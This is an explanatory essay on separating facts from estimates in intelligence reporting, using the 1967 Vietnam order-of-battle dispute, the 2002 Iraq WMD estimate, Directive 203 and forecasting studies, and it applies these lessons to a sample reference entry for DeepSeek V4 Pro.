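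## The 1967 dispute over enemy troop numbers in Vietnam

An order of battle is an army's reference list of enemy units and the number of people in them. In the summer of 1967, the US military command in Vietnam listed just under 300,000 enemy personnel in South Vietnam, while CIA analysts thought the total was probably nearer 500,000. The two sides used overlapping evidence and nearly agreed on the number of full-time soldiers, but they disagreed, mainly about whether to include part-time village forces in the total.

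### An old guess and new documents

For well over a year the command had listed 112,760 "irregulars", a category that combined guerrillas with village self-defence forces. Despite its precision, the figure barely differed from a guess made in 1962. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, Ford quotes George Allen, a senior CIA specialist on Vietnam, who recalled that the command had done "almost no real research" on these forces and had kept the "guesstimate" of Allen's own team. Ford, a retired CIA officer who had drafted many estimates on Vietnam, generally sides with the agency's analysts.

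From the second half of 1965, US forces captured large numbers of enemy documents. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, worked through them and suggested in September 1966 that the command should at least double its figure for irregulars. A few months later, he put their number at 250,000 to 300,000 in a study with 83 footnotes. The CIA never published the study. Adams recalled in a memo, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), that the stated reason was that the command was about to publish its own study.

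By December 1966 Adams had estimated total enemy forces at 600,000. Many colleagues thought this too high, but they agreed that the command's total was much too low. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted one agreed figure for a special national intelligence estimate, SNIE 14.3-67. When the analysts couldn't agree in Washington, he sent a team led by George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnam, to Saigon in September 1967.

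Walsh (1975), in *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams*, a CIA paper that defends the agency against Adams's later charges, sets out the competing figures. They are in thousands here:

| Category | Washington's August draft | Military command | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces (regular soldiers) | 121 | 119 | 118 |
| Support troops | 40–60 | 29 | 35–40 |
| Guerrillas | 60–100 | 65 | 70–90 |
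| **Military force** | **221–281** | **213** | **223–248** |
| Political cadre | 90 | 85 | 75–85 |
| Self-defence forces and similar groups | 120 | no figure | no figure |
| **Sum of the rows with figures** | **431–491** | **298** | **298–333** |

The August draft's total was between 133,000 and 193,000 higher than the command's. Self-defence forces and similar groups accounted for 120,000 of that difference, and regular soldiers for only 2,000.

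### The command's reasons

The command had a reasonable case for leaving these groups out. SNIE 14.3-67, which the Declassified Documents Reference System archive lists as *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), describes the self-defence forces as people of all ages, many of them women, who were largely unarmed and only partly trained. They built bunkers, gave warning of approaching troops and defended their own villages, generally part-time. Counting them the same as full-time infantry makes the total a poor guide to the attacks an army should expect.

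According to Walsh, the CIA agreed that these forces weren't part of the combat threat. But it wanted its assessment to cover the whole organisation, which the United States was trying to defeat. The self-defence forces also killed and wounded allied soldiers when defending their villages.

The command also had strict rules of evidence. Analysts add a unit to an order of battle only when they have evidence such as prisoners captured from it or a certain number of official documents from its headquarters, so the count is conservative and lags behind events. An estimate of enemy forces uses looser rules and fills known gaps with judgement, so it is usually higher. The command was keeping something close to a reference record while the CIA was making an estimate, and both presented their figures as the enemy's strength. Carver wrote in *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968) that the command's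 methods ensured careful work but did "not produce best estimates of an actual state of affairs". The command's old figure of 112,760 had not met this standard of evidence either.

A third reason concerned comparisons over time. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned that including the self-defence forces would raise the total from the 299,000 given to the press to between 420,000 and 431,000. He expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". Abrams was right that a new category could look like a surge in recruitment. Carver later explained that the CIA's figures were higher mostly because they included people earlier counts had omitted, and that most components had shrunk since 1966. But the command could have dealt with this problem by recalculating the earlier totals under the new rule and publishing both series.

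### The 300,000 ceiling

The total number of enemy troops mattered because the United States was fighting a war of attrition. In mid-1967 the command's staff predicted that the enemy would soon reach a "crossover point", when it would lose troops faster than it could replace them. *CBS and the Defendants Battle Back* recounts Allen's testimony at the 1984 trial of General William Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS. Allen said that a commander in a war of attrition needs the enemy's numbers to know whether he is winning.

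Leaving out the self-defence forces made the crossover look closer than it was. SNIE 14.3-67 acknowledged that the enemy's military losses included some members of the excluded groups. Suppose 100 people die in a month and 30 of them belonged to village self-defence forces. An analyst who subtracts all 100 from a total that never included those 30 overstates the enemy's decline by 30. Carver objected to the same error in March 1968, when the command was deducting every reported death from its count of the military force.

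Officials in Saigon were open with one another about the politics of the troop numbers. Abrams wrote that "we have been projecting an image of success". Ambassador Ellsworth Bunker warned the White House that the result would be "devastating" if it leaked that the enemy was statistically stronger than ever. According to Allen, Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point".

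Carver cabled Helms on 10 September that the command's officers were evidently under orders not to go above 300,000. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's order-of-battle section, had told Allen in July that he privately agreed with the CIA's figure of 500,000 but had to stay within the limit. He and the command's former intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, testified similarly at the CBS trial.

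The command argued in Saigon that it knew too little about the self-defence forces to estimate their numbers. But Adams pointed out that a draft study by the command's own intelligence staff, dated September 1967, gave about 100,000 for the self-defence forces and 20,000 for the secret self-defence forces, which worked in government-held and contested areas. The total, 120,000, matched the figure in Washington's August draft. The command could defend its definition of a combat force, but not its claim that nobody could estimate the rest.

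### What the November estimate left out

After three days of heated argument in Saigon, Carver accepted a compromise in which the command raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops, and the CIA gave up its figure for the self-defence forces. Adams, who was on Carver's team, called it "rug bazaar bargaining". He also said that a cable from Helms had left them no choice, though Walsh insists there was no such cable. Helms said in 1992 that he didn't remember sending one, but that Carver already knew "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to".

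The result was an accepted judgement of the kind Martin wanted in reference works, but the agencies accepted it because they had to agree, not because either side had convinced the other.

SNIE 14.3-67, issued on 13 November 1967, gave the size of the military force as "at least" 223,000 to 248,000. It said that the current size of the self-defence forces and similar groups could not be estimated with any confidence, though some documents suggested about 150,000 self-defence members in early 1966. It gave no grand total, on the grounds that this would mean adding groups with ["widely different missions and degrees of skill or dedication"], but it acknowledged that the whole organisation was "of course considerably greater" than the military force.

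 A careful reader could therefore work out that the total was incomplete, as the estimate's own text made clear.

Few senior readers were likely to notice the caveats in the 1967 estimate. Ford notes that these sat deep in the text, while the conclusions and a table prominently listed figures for regular forces and guerrillas. An estimate of July 1966 had given 285,000 to 305,000 troops, so anyone who compared the two documents saw a large fall. Ford puts the fall at close to 100,000, but he leaves out the support troops, and including them makes it nearer 60,000. The drafters did explain that the categories had changed. The command then announced that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000, but the lower figure fits the military force alone.

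Even the guerrilla figure depended on how guerrillas were defined. Captured documents from early 1966 gave 170,000 to 180,000 guerrillas. The drafters thought this "almost certainly exaggerated", partly because the Communists sometimes counted other groups as guerrillas, and settled on 70,000 to 90,000. Adams replied that if 170,000 had been correct, the drafters' range implied a fall of 47 to 59 percent, while the population under Communist control had fallen by only 31 percent. He wanted the top of the range raised to at least 120,000.

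Adams also complained that the drafters refused to add up the numbers because, they said, one shouldn't add apples and oranges. They were right that the sum would measure fighting power poorly, but that didn't justify leaving a row without a current figure, since readers tend to treat a missing number as zero. A rough range, marked as uncertain and kept out of the military total, would have met both objections.

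### What the Tet offensive showed

At the end of January 1968, Communist forces attacked Saigon and 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in two days. The scale of the offensive is not enough to confirm the CIA analysts' higher totals, although Ford concludes that it is. The command put the attacking force at 77,000, about a third of the military force in the November estimate. Even if that figure was too low, the enemy could have mounted a very large offensive under either side's total.

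Tet was better evidence about the excluded categories. By 21 February the CIA had enough evidence to judge that the enemy had committed many irregulars of various types, and Carver suspected that secret self-defence members had done much of the fighting in the cities. This undermined the command's claim that such groups had no military significance, but did not show how large they were.

The command's own figures were also no longer consistent. It reported 38,600 enemy dead. A CIA officer applied a ratio of 1.5 wounded for each death, which implied 57,900 wounded and 96,500 total casualties, more than the 77,000 attackers the command had counted. The command must have undercounted the attackers, overcounted the casualties, or both, but the arithmetic alone can't show which.

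Carver later argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that the Saigon figures were roughly right. That is weak evidence, because an army can fail to follow up for many reasons, including heavy losses. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his own memo of March 1968, which put enemy strength before Tet at 515,000 to 600,000.

A higher count did not guarantee a better forecast either. Most CIA analysts in Washington believed the enemy was far larger than the command admitted, yet they expected a long war of attrition. In November and December, the agency's Saigon station used captured documents and prisoner interrogations to warn of an all-out offensive. Carver forwarded the main warning to the White House with a note that questioned its assumptions. A higher count may have helped one commander, General Frederick Weyand, who believed that headquarters was underestimating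 local Communist forces. His warnings, based largely on enemy radio traffic, persuaded Westmoreland to bring troops back towards Saigon before the attack.

### Publishing the counting rules

In May 1968 Helms told the White House that the two sides could not agree. The military's range was 280,000 to 330,000. The CIA's was 450,000 to 600,000, including 90,000 to 140,000 irregulars whom the command still refused to count. Without the irregulars, the CIA's range would have been roughly 360,000 to 460,000, still above the military's. The separate ranges showed that the dispute was no longer only about definitions, a fact obscured by the single range the two sides had agreed on in November.

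Choosing the categories is a judgement, even when every number in them is accurate. In tests of AI models, one tester may count a task as solved only if the model succeeds repeatedly without help, while another counts a single success after an expert's hint. Both can report honestly on the same attempts and reach very different totals. A reference baseline should show the counting rule beside the total, give excluded results their own row, and name the testers who would count differently. If its editors change the rule, they should recalculate the old entries.

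Editors of a capability baseline also need to tell readers how strict its rule for inclusion is. A baseline that admits only repeatedly confirmed abilities will tend to understate what models can do, just as the order of battle tended to understate enemy strength. Editors should call such a list a minimum and put any best guess in a separate estimate. When figures are still in dispute, they could follow the example of SNIE 14.3-1-67, an earlier 1967 estimate. SNIE 14.3-1-67 named every category of enemy force, gave a number only for the regular forces, and said in a footnote that new figures for the others would follow.

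## The 2002 Iraq estimate, its public version and the rules that followed

In October 2002, officials published a version of a classified estimate on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the original's caveats. The American public couldn't find those caveats by reading further, as readers of the 1967 Vietnam estimate could. The public version also repeated serious errors in the original. US intelligence agencies later adopted detailed rules for how analysts should write estimates, but those rules barely cover how officials turn an estimate into a public document.

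### Two documents in four days

In September 2002, with Congress about to vote on war, four senators pressed for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. One of them, Richard Durbin, also asked for an unclassified summary for the public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) records that officials circulated a draft on 23 September, analysts from the different agencies reviewed it in one day, on the 25th, and the agency heads approved it on 1 October. Ideally, the officers in charge would have had about three months. They also skipped the usual outside review. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body that produces these estimates, told the committee that outside experts would have been "an amen chorus".

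On 4 October the CIA's director, George Tenet, published a white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Work on it had begun in May, when a committee of senior White House and agency deputies asked for a public paper, although it looked like a summary of the estimate. Staff later decided the draft's opening summary was weak. By then the estimate was under way, so they took its key judgements (the main conclusions listed at the front) and edited them for release.

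In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados treats the early drafts as evidence of an effort to build public support for an invasion. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. Both could be right, since a government can order a paper that supports its case without pressing any analyst to change a judgement.

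### What changed in the public version

In July 2003 the government declassified the key judgements of the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), so anyone can compare them with the white paper. In these passages, CW and BW stand for chemical and biological warfare.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", Saddam Hussein probably has at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the last year | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" |
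| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" and can quickly turn such agents into weapons | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" and can quickly turn such agents into weapons, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Drones | Iraq is developing a drone that is probably for delivering biological agents; the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees and thinks its main role is reconnaissance | "Most analysts believe" that the drone is probably for delivering biological agents; the Air Force's view does not appear |

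The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five key findings that lost the words "we judge" or "we assess" in the public white paper. The white paper also left out the estimate's box of confidence levels and its statement that the agencies had no specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes.

The intelligence officer who oversaw the white paper told the committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" only for style. He didn't know whether the paper would come out under the agencies' name, and without a named author, "we" would refer to nobody. He also thought the heading "Key Judgments" made clear that everything under it was an assessment.

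This explains why the editors removed "we", but not why they also removed expressions of doubt. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed uncertainty, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 editors sometimes kept the uncertainty too, changing "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" in the estimate to "Saddam probably does not yet have nuclear weapons" in the CIA paper. They made the same substitution in a sentence about chemical fillings for missile warheads. For the biological agents in the table, they cut the qualifying phrase without replacing it.

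The white paper also obscured which agencies disagreed. Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and according to the estimate, "most agencies" believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, where the government's nuclear experts worked, thought they probably weren't. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department and thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. In the white paper, "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and "some" thought conventional weapons were more likely.

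According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the four agencies that analysed intelligence from all sources had split two against two. The count reached "most" only because it included two agencies whose main job was collecting intercepts and satellite images. A reader would probably have pictured a few individual sceptics.

Officials told the committee that they never reveal disagreements between agencies in public documents, because the country concerned might learn which cover story would be believable. That worry is reasonable in general, but the white paper already contained the rival explanation of the tubes, so withholding the Energy Department's name protected very little. It also kept the public from learning that the leading experts on the subject were among the doubters.

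A committee aide said that Tenet and the official who had overseen the estimate "did not know and could not explain" who had added the words about the US homeland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The estimate itself said that Iraq would probably attempt attacks on the United States if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to assess whether it would.

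The white paper omitted that discussion. Officials said it was outside the paper's scope, and that they didn't want to tell Saddam what they thought he was thinking. Tenet gave a similar reason in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, but he also declassified in it the judgement that Iraq for now appeared to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. He left out the analysts' explanation that Iraq feared giving Washington a stronger case for war. The CIA could likewise have released the conclusion in the white paper without revealing the reasoning.

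Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, slightly overstated the pattern when he said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards a more dangerous Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment comparison also lists omissions that arguably made the public version milder, including a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. This mixture is consistent with careless editing as well as deliberate exaggeration. Either way, readers in October 2002 had no way to see that anything had changed.

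Readers of the public version would have been better off with a censored copy of the original. If officials had blacked out only the secret parts of the key judgements, readers would have seen the words "we judge" and been able to tell where text was missing. The government released excerpts of the estimate itself in July 2003, four months after the invasion. AI companies that publish redacted reports, as Anthropic does with its risk reports, face the same choice between cutting sensitive text and rewriting it.

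### Errors in the estimate itself

Even a public version that faithfully reproduced the classified estimate would have misled people. Both documents included the unqualified statement "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons," and the classified one assigned high confidence to it. Searchers found no such stockpiles after the invasion.

The committee reported in July 2004, before the search had ended, so it assessed whether the intelligence available in 2002 supported the estimate's conclusions, not whether they were accurate. It found that most of the major key judgements either overstated the intelligence or were not supported by it, but it considered the judgements on ballistic missiles reasonable.

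Most of what analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors had left in December 1998. Analysts knew that Iraq had lied to the inspectors and was importing equipment with both civilian and military uses, but not whether it had kept its old weapons or what the equipment was for. The committee thought it reasonable to suspect the worst, but objected that the estimate "portrayed what intelligence analysts thought and assessed as what they knew".

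The body of the white paper shows how easily a record can turn into an estimate. The record showed that UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of more than 40,000 chemical munitions, and that Iraq had not accounted for 15,000 artillery rockets of a type it had once used to deliver nerve agents. The paper concludes from such gaps that Iraq was keeping a stockpile, but the missing rockets could also have been fired or destroyed without paperwork. "Unaccounted for" can lead readers to treat missing evidence as a finding, as "could not rule out" can in reports on AI models.

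The committee also found that analysts had based judgements on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainty, which it called "layering". The claims about renewed chemical production and a stockpile of up to 500 tons rested largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgement rested largely on another, that a particular type of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Suppose the inferences from truck to weapons activity, from activity to the movement of weapons, and from movement to new production each had an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were. The chance that all three were right would then be about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

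A separate reference record might have helped here. An entry that gave only the date and place of each truck sighting would have let a sceptical reader see how little evidence the estimate rested on and how old the verified facts were.

But a record could have helped only so much, because the presumption that Iraq had weapons affected which facts people collected. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the officers who ran human sources were told to find out how many weapons Iraq had and where it had hidden them. Nobody had asked them to find out whether the weapons existed. Analysts tended to dismiss sources who denied that the programmes existed as lying or uninformed. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate, many analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. A reference work compiled by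 the same people from the same reporting would have had the same slant, and readers might have trusted it more because it looked like plain fact.

### Directive 203

Congress responded in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which requires regular reviews of intelligence reports. Reviewers should check whether a report properly expresses uncertainty and whether it distinguishes between "underlying intelligence and the assumptions and judgments of analysts", according to the codified text on GovInfo. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on the Iraq failure, found that analysts had difficulty stating their assumptions and telling policymakers plainly what they didn't know.

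The Act also created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. In 2007 the office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, and in January 2015 it replaced this with the current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also has nine standards for the writing itself, under which analysts should:

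1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements
4. analyse alternatives
5. address what matters to the customer and what follows from the analysis
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how their judgements have changed, or that they haven't
8. make accurate judgements, including difficult ones
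9. use visual material where it helps

The third standard requires what Kent had wished for, that a report make clear which statements convey underlying intelligence and which convey assumptions or judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument and affects how the analyst interprets the information. A judgement is a conclusion that the analyst draws from the information, the analysis and the assumptions together. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is "the linchpin of an argument" or when it bridges an important gap in the information, and they should explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the judgement if detected.

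For Iraq, this would have meant writing something like, "We assume that Iraq wants this equipment for weapons. If it wants it for civilian industry, we have little evidence of a growing programme." Analysts had taken Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of guilt, although Iraq also used them for legitimate imports. They could also have written down in advance that a clean inspection of the vaccine institute would lower their estimate, which would have made the result harder to explain away in November.

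An AI developer could do the same in its reports. If it judges that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, it could state its assumption that the test questions measure the dangerous skill, and say what result would change its judgment.

The directive gives two sets of terms for likelihood. Analysts must use one set, and the office strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
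|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The meanings of these words have changed since Kent's day. His "probable" covered about 63 to 87 percent, so an event with a 60 percent chance is "probable" under the directive but fell below his range. Readers who don't have the scale at hand may assume a different one, which is a good reason to print the number beside the word.

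The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in their judgement, which depends on such things as the quality of the sources and the soundness of the logic. A gambler might give both an ordinary coin and a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed a 50 percent chance of heads, but would have far more confidence in the figure for the ordinary coin. Likewise, an estimate of a 30 percent chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon would deserve more confidence if it came from a large trial than from three experts' guesses. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

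The office has since made two technical amendments, one concerning the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and the other requiring annual training in the standards. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives still showed the 2015 text and no replacement.

The directive has no specific rule for making a public version. Its standards apply to every analytic product, which should include unclassified ones, but they might not cover a paper issued in the name of the whole government, as the officer in 2002 thought the white paper might be. A short additional rule would close this gap. Whoever prepares a public version would be allowed to remove facts, but would have to keep the stated likelihood of every remaining judgement and say how many agencies disagreed with it.

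### Whether the rules work

Analysts don't always follow the rules, and some were not taught them. DoD Inspector General (2023) found that new analysts at four military intelligence organisations received no training in Directive 203 during the pandemic. One of the four, Cyber Command, had no programme for reviewing its own reports against the standards.

Even people who know the rule on confidence well have had trouble with it. A National Intelligence University research note, which ODNI (2024) released under a freedom of information request, covers developments up to April 2019. The 2007 directive told analysts to give confidence levels but didn't define them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, then disagreed about what each level required. All of them put the most weight on sources, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk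 of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow statements that combined likelihood and confidence, which led to the rule that keeps the two in separate sentences, but according to the note the confusion continued.

The note suggests that the problem may lie in the idea of confidence itself, and illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Analysts can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that they have moderate confidence in this judgement. But if they write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that they have low confidence, they contradict themselves, because thin evidence should have kept them from being almost certain. Likelihood and confidence therefore overlap, and putting them in separate sentences can't fix that. The note offers four options (improve the guidance, rebuild the concept,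 replace it or do nothing), and colleagues are invited to vote on them. For reports on AI, it would probably be better to skip the confidence grades and describe the evidence in a sentence: how many testers there were, how long they had and what they couldn't try.

The note rests on official documents and colleagues' comments, and includes no measurement of whether confidence levels made anyone's judgements better or worse. The best source for measurements of accuracy is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), a study of the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. From March 2005 to December 2011, the division's 15 analysts attached a number, on a nine-step scale from 0/10 to 10/10, to most of their unconditional forecasts. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, not in the finished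 versions that clients received.

The division's reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The rest were explanations or conditional forecasts. About 16 percent of the unconditional forecasts had no probability because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to translate into one. Outside experts then checked what had happened. For roughly a fifth of the forecasts with a probability, the wording was too imprecise or the evidence too mixed to give a clear answer. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

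In 94 percent of these forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't. A stricter measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The analysts averaged 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. When Mandel and Barnes counted the excluded vague forecasts as 50 percent guesses, the average rose only to 0.097, so the exclusions don't explain the good result.

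The analysts were mainly underconfident. Events happened more often than their "likely" forecasts implied and less often than their "unlikely" ones did, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes could detect this only because the division had recorded its probabilities as numbers. Moving every 75 percent forecast to 90, every 90 to 100, and so on down the scale, cut the average error in the probabilities from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They chose that correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might do less well on new ones, and they warn other organisations not to copy it blindly.

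A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and translated the wording into numbers for the 2,013 that allowed it. Those forecasts were also accurate but underconfident, and key judgements did as well as the rest. US reports have been harder to score. In one American project, people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities that the wording implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that their estimates closely tracked their own forecasts, so the scores may partly reflect the readers' opinions.

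The Canadian results are encouraging about forecasts, but they are little help in judging errors like those of 2002. The worst claims about Iraq concerned what it already had, while Mandel and Barnes scored only predictions of events that outsiders could later check. They also had no comparison group of analysts who worked without numbers, so the numbers may have made the forecasts easier to score without making them better.

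Neither the university's note nor the Canadian study can show whether facts and judgements belong in separate documents. The note is about labels inside a report, and the Canadian forecasts all came from one unit's ordinary reports, with no second format for comparison. Researchers could test the question directly by giving some officials a single report with its judgements clearly labelled, and others the same material as a reference work and an estimate. They could then ask both groups which claims rested on current evidence. The material would ideally include a claim like the one about Iraq's chemical stockpile, which is in the present tense but whose last solid facts are years old.

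## DeepSeek V4 Pro written up as a reference entry and as an estimate

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its language model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The model suits a trial entry in a reference baseline because anyone can download it, DeepSeek published a long technical report on how the model was built, and CAISI published its own tests a week later. These sources agree on most basic facts. But DeepSeek put its model three to six months behind the best American ones, while CAISI put it about eight months behind, so the case also tests how to separate facts from estimates.

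### The entry

Most of the values below come from the evaluation CAISI published on 1 May 2026, DeepSeek's short model card (2026), and the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The figure for training compute follows a rule in *Estimation*, the guide to a public database of AI models maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The date of the later version comes from SemiAnalysis, and the later price from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*.

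Each value has one of three marks. "Measured" means someone other than the developer tested it under stated conditions. "Reported" means the developer or another company states it. "Inferred" means someone worked it out from other values.

| Field | Value | Source and date | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek, April 2026 | Reported |
| Version | V4 Pro preview; V4-Pro-0813 replaced it on 13 August 2026 | SemiAnalysis, undated | Reported |
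| Release date | 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek, April 2026 | Reported |
| Access to weights | Free download under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use | DeepSeek, April 2026 | Reported |
| Size | 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Reported |
| Training compute | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations (range 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵), pre-training only | Calculated by Epoch AI's rule from figures in *DeepSeek-V4* | Inferred |
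| Price per million tokens | $1.74 in, $3.48 out | CAISI, May 2026 | Reported |
| Later price | $1.50 in, $3.20 out | Artificial Analysis, after August 2026 | Reported |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | CAISI, April 2026 | Measured |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74%, with a standard agent and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens | CAISI, April 2026 | Measured |
| The same test, run by the developer | 80.6%, with DeepSeek's own agent and up to 500 steps | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Reported |
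| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 44%, with a standard agent and a budget of 1 million weighted tokens | CAISI, April 2026 | Measured |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | CAISI, April 2026 | Measured |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, extrapolated from a subset of the samples | CAISI, April 2026 | Inferred |
| Score when every attempt must succeed | No figure | None | Not tested by CAISI |
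| Known incidents | No figure | None | Not checked |
| Safeguards | The model card lists none | DeepSeek, April 2026 | Not tested by CAISI |

All scores are for the preview at its highest reasoning setting. A token is a word or piece of a word.

Even the simplest fields involve small decisions. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a page for developers, dates the same download to 23 April, perhaps because of time zones. The model card lists its publication date as 27 April and its last update as 24 April, so at least one of those is wrong. These discrepancies are minor, but printing the source beside each date lets readers judge them for themselves.

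In August, TMTPost's *DeepSeekV4 Pro正式版深夜现身官网，测评超越Fable 5*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reported that DeepSeek's online service now supplied V4-Pro-0813 under the old name, "deepseek-v4-pro". Anyone who repeated CAISI's tests through that service in September would have tested a different model, and might have concluded that CAISI had made a mistake. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a hosting company's copy of the new model card, describes "greatly enhanced agentic capabilities", so the April scores for agent tasks probably understate the new version. An editor following Joseph Martin's rule of revising when events require it would have opened a new entry on 13 August and kept the old one. People who downloaded the preview can still test it, which they could not do with a closed model that its developer had withdrawn.

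Dating a finding also keeps it true after a later one supersedes it. In May, CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated "to date". CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, according to NIST, its parent agency. The May finding remains correct as of May, whatever the later assessment found.

List prices are a poor guide to what a task will cost, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI chose for comparison, costs less than V4 Pro for new input ($0.75 per million tokens) and more for output ($4.50). CAISI compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. That comparison would be more useful to a buyer than the price list, and it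 belongs in the full record behind the entry.

The row for incidents has no figure because none of the table's sources covers them. An editor should write "not checked" there rather than "none" until somebody has searched police reports, security companies' publications and incident databases. Readers could easily mistake a blank for zero, as they could with a row in the 1967 estimate on Vietnam that had no number.

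The safeguards row is nearly as empty. The model card refers users of DeepSeek's online service to its terms of use, and people who download the weights to the licence. CAISI had tested older DeepSeek models and reported security shortcomings and censorship. An editor could reasonably link to that evaluation, but not copy its results into this entry, because DeepSeek may have changed how it trains its models to refuse requests.

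### How Epoch estimates training compute

DeepSeek's model card doesn't give the model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Analysts want the figure because more compute has consistently produced better models. Governments have also used it in law, as when the EU's AI Act in 2024 set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for extra duties on developers.

Epoch AI copies the figure from the developer if there is one, and otherwise estimates it in one of three ways. It prefers to count operations. During training, each token passes forward through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

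compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, and Epoch's rule counts only those. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would make the figure about 33 times too high.

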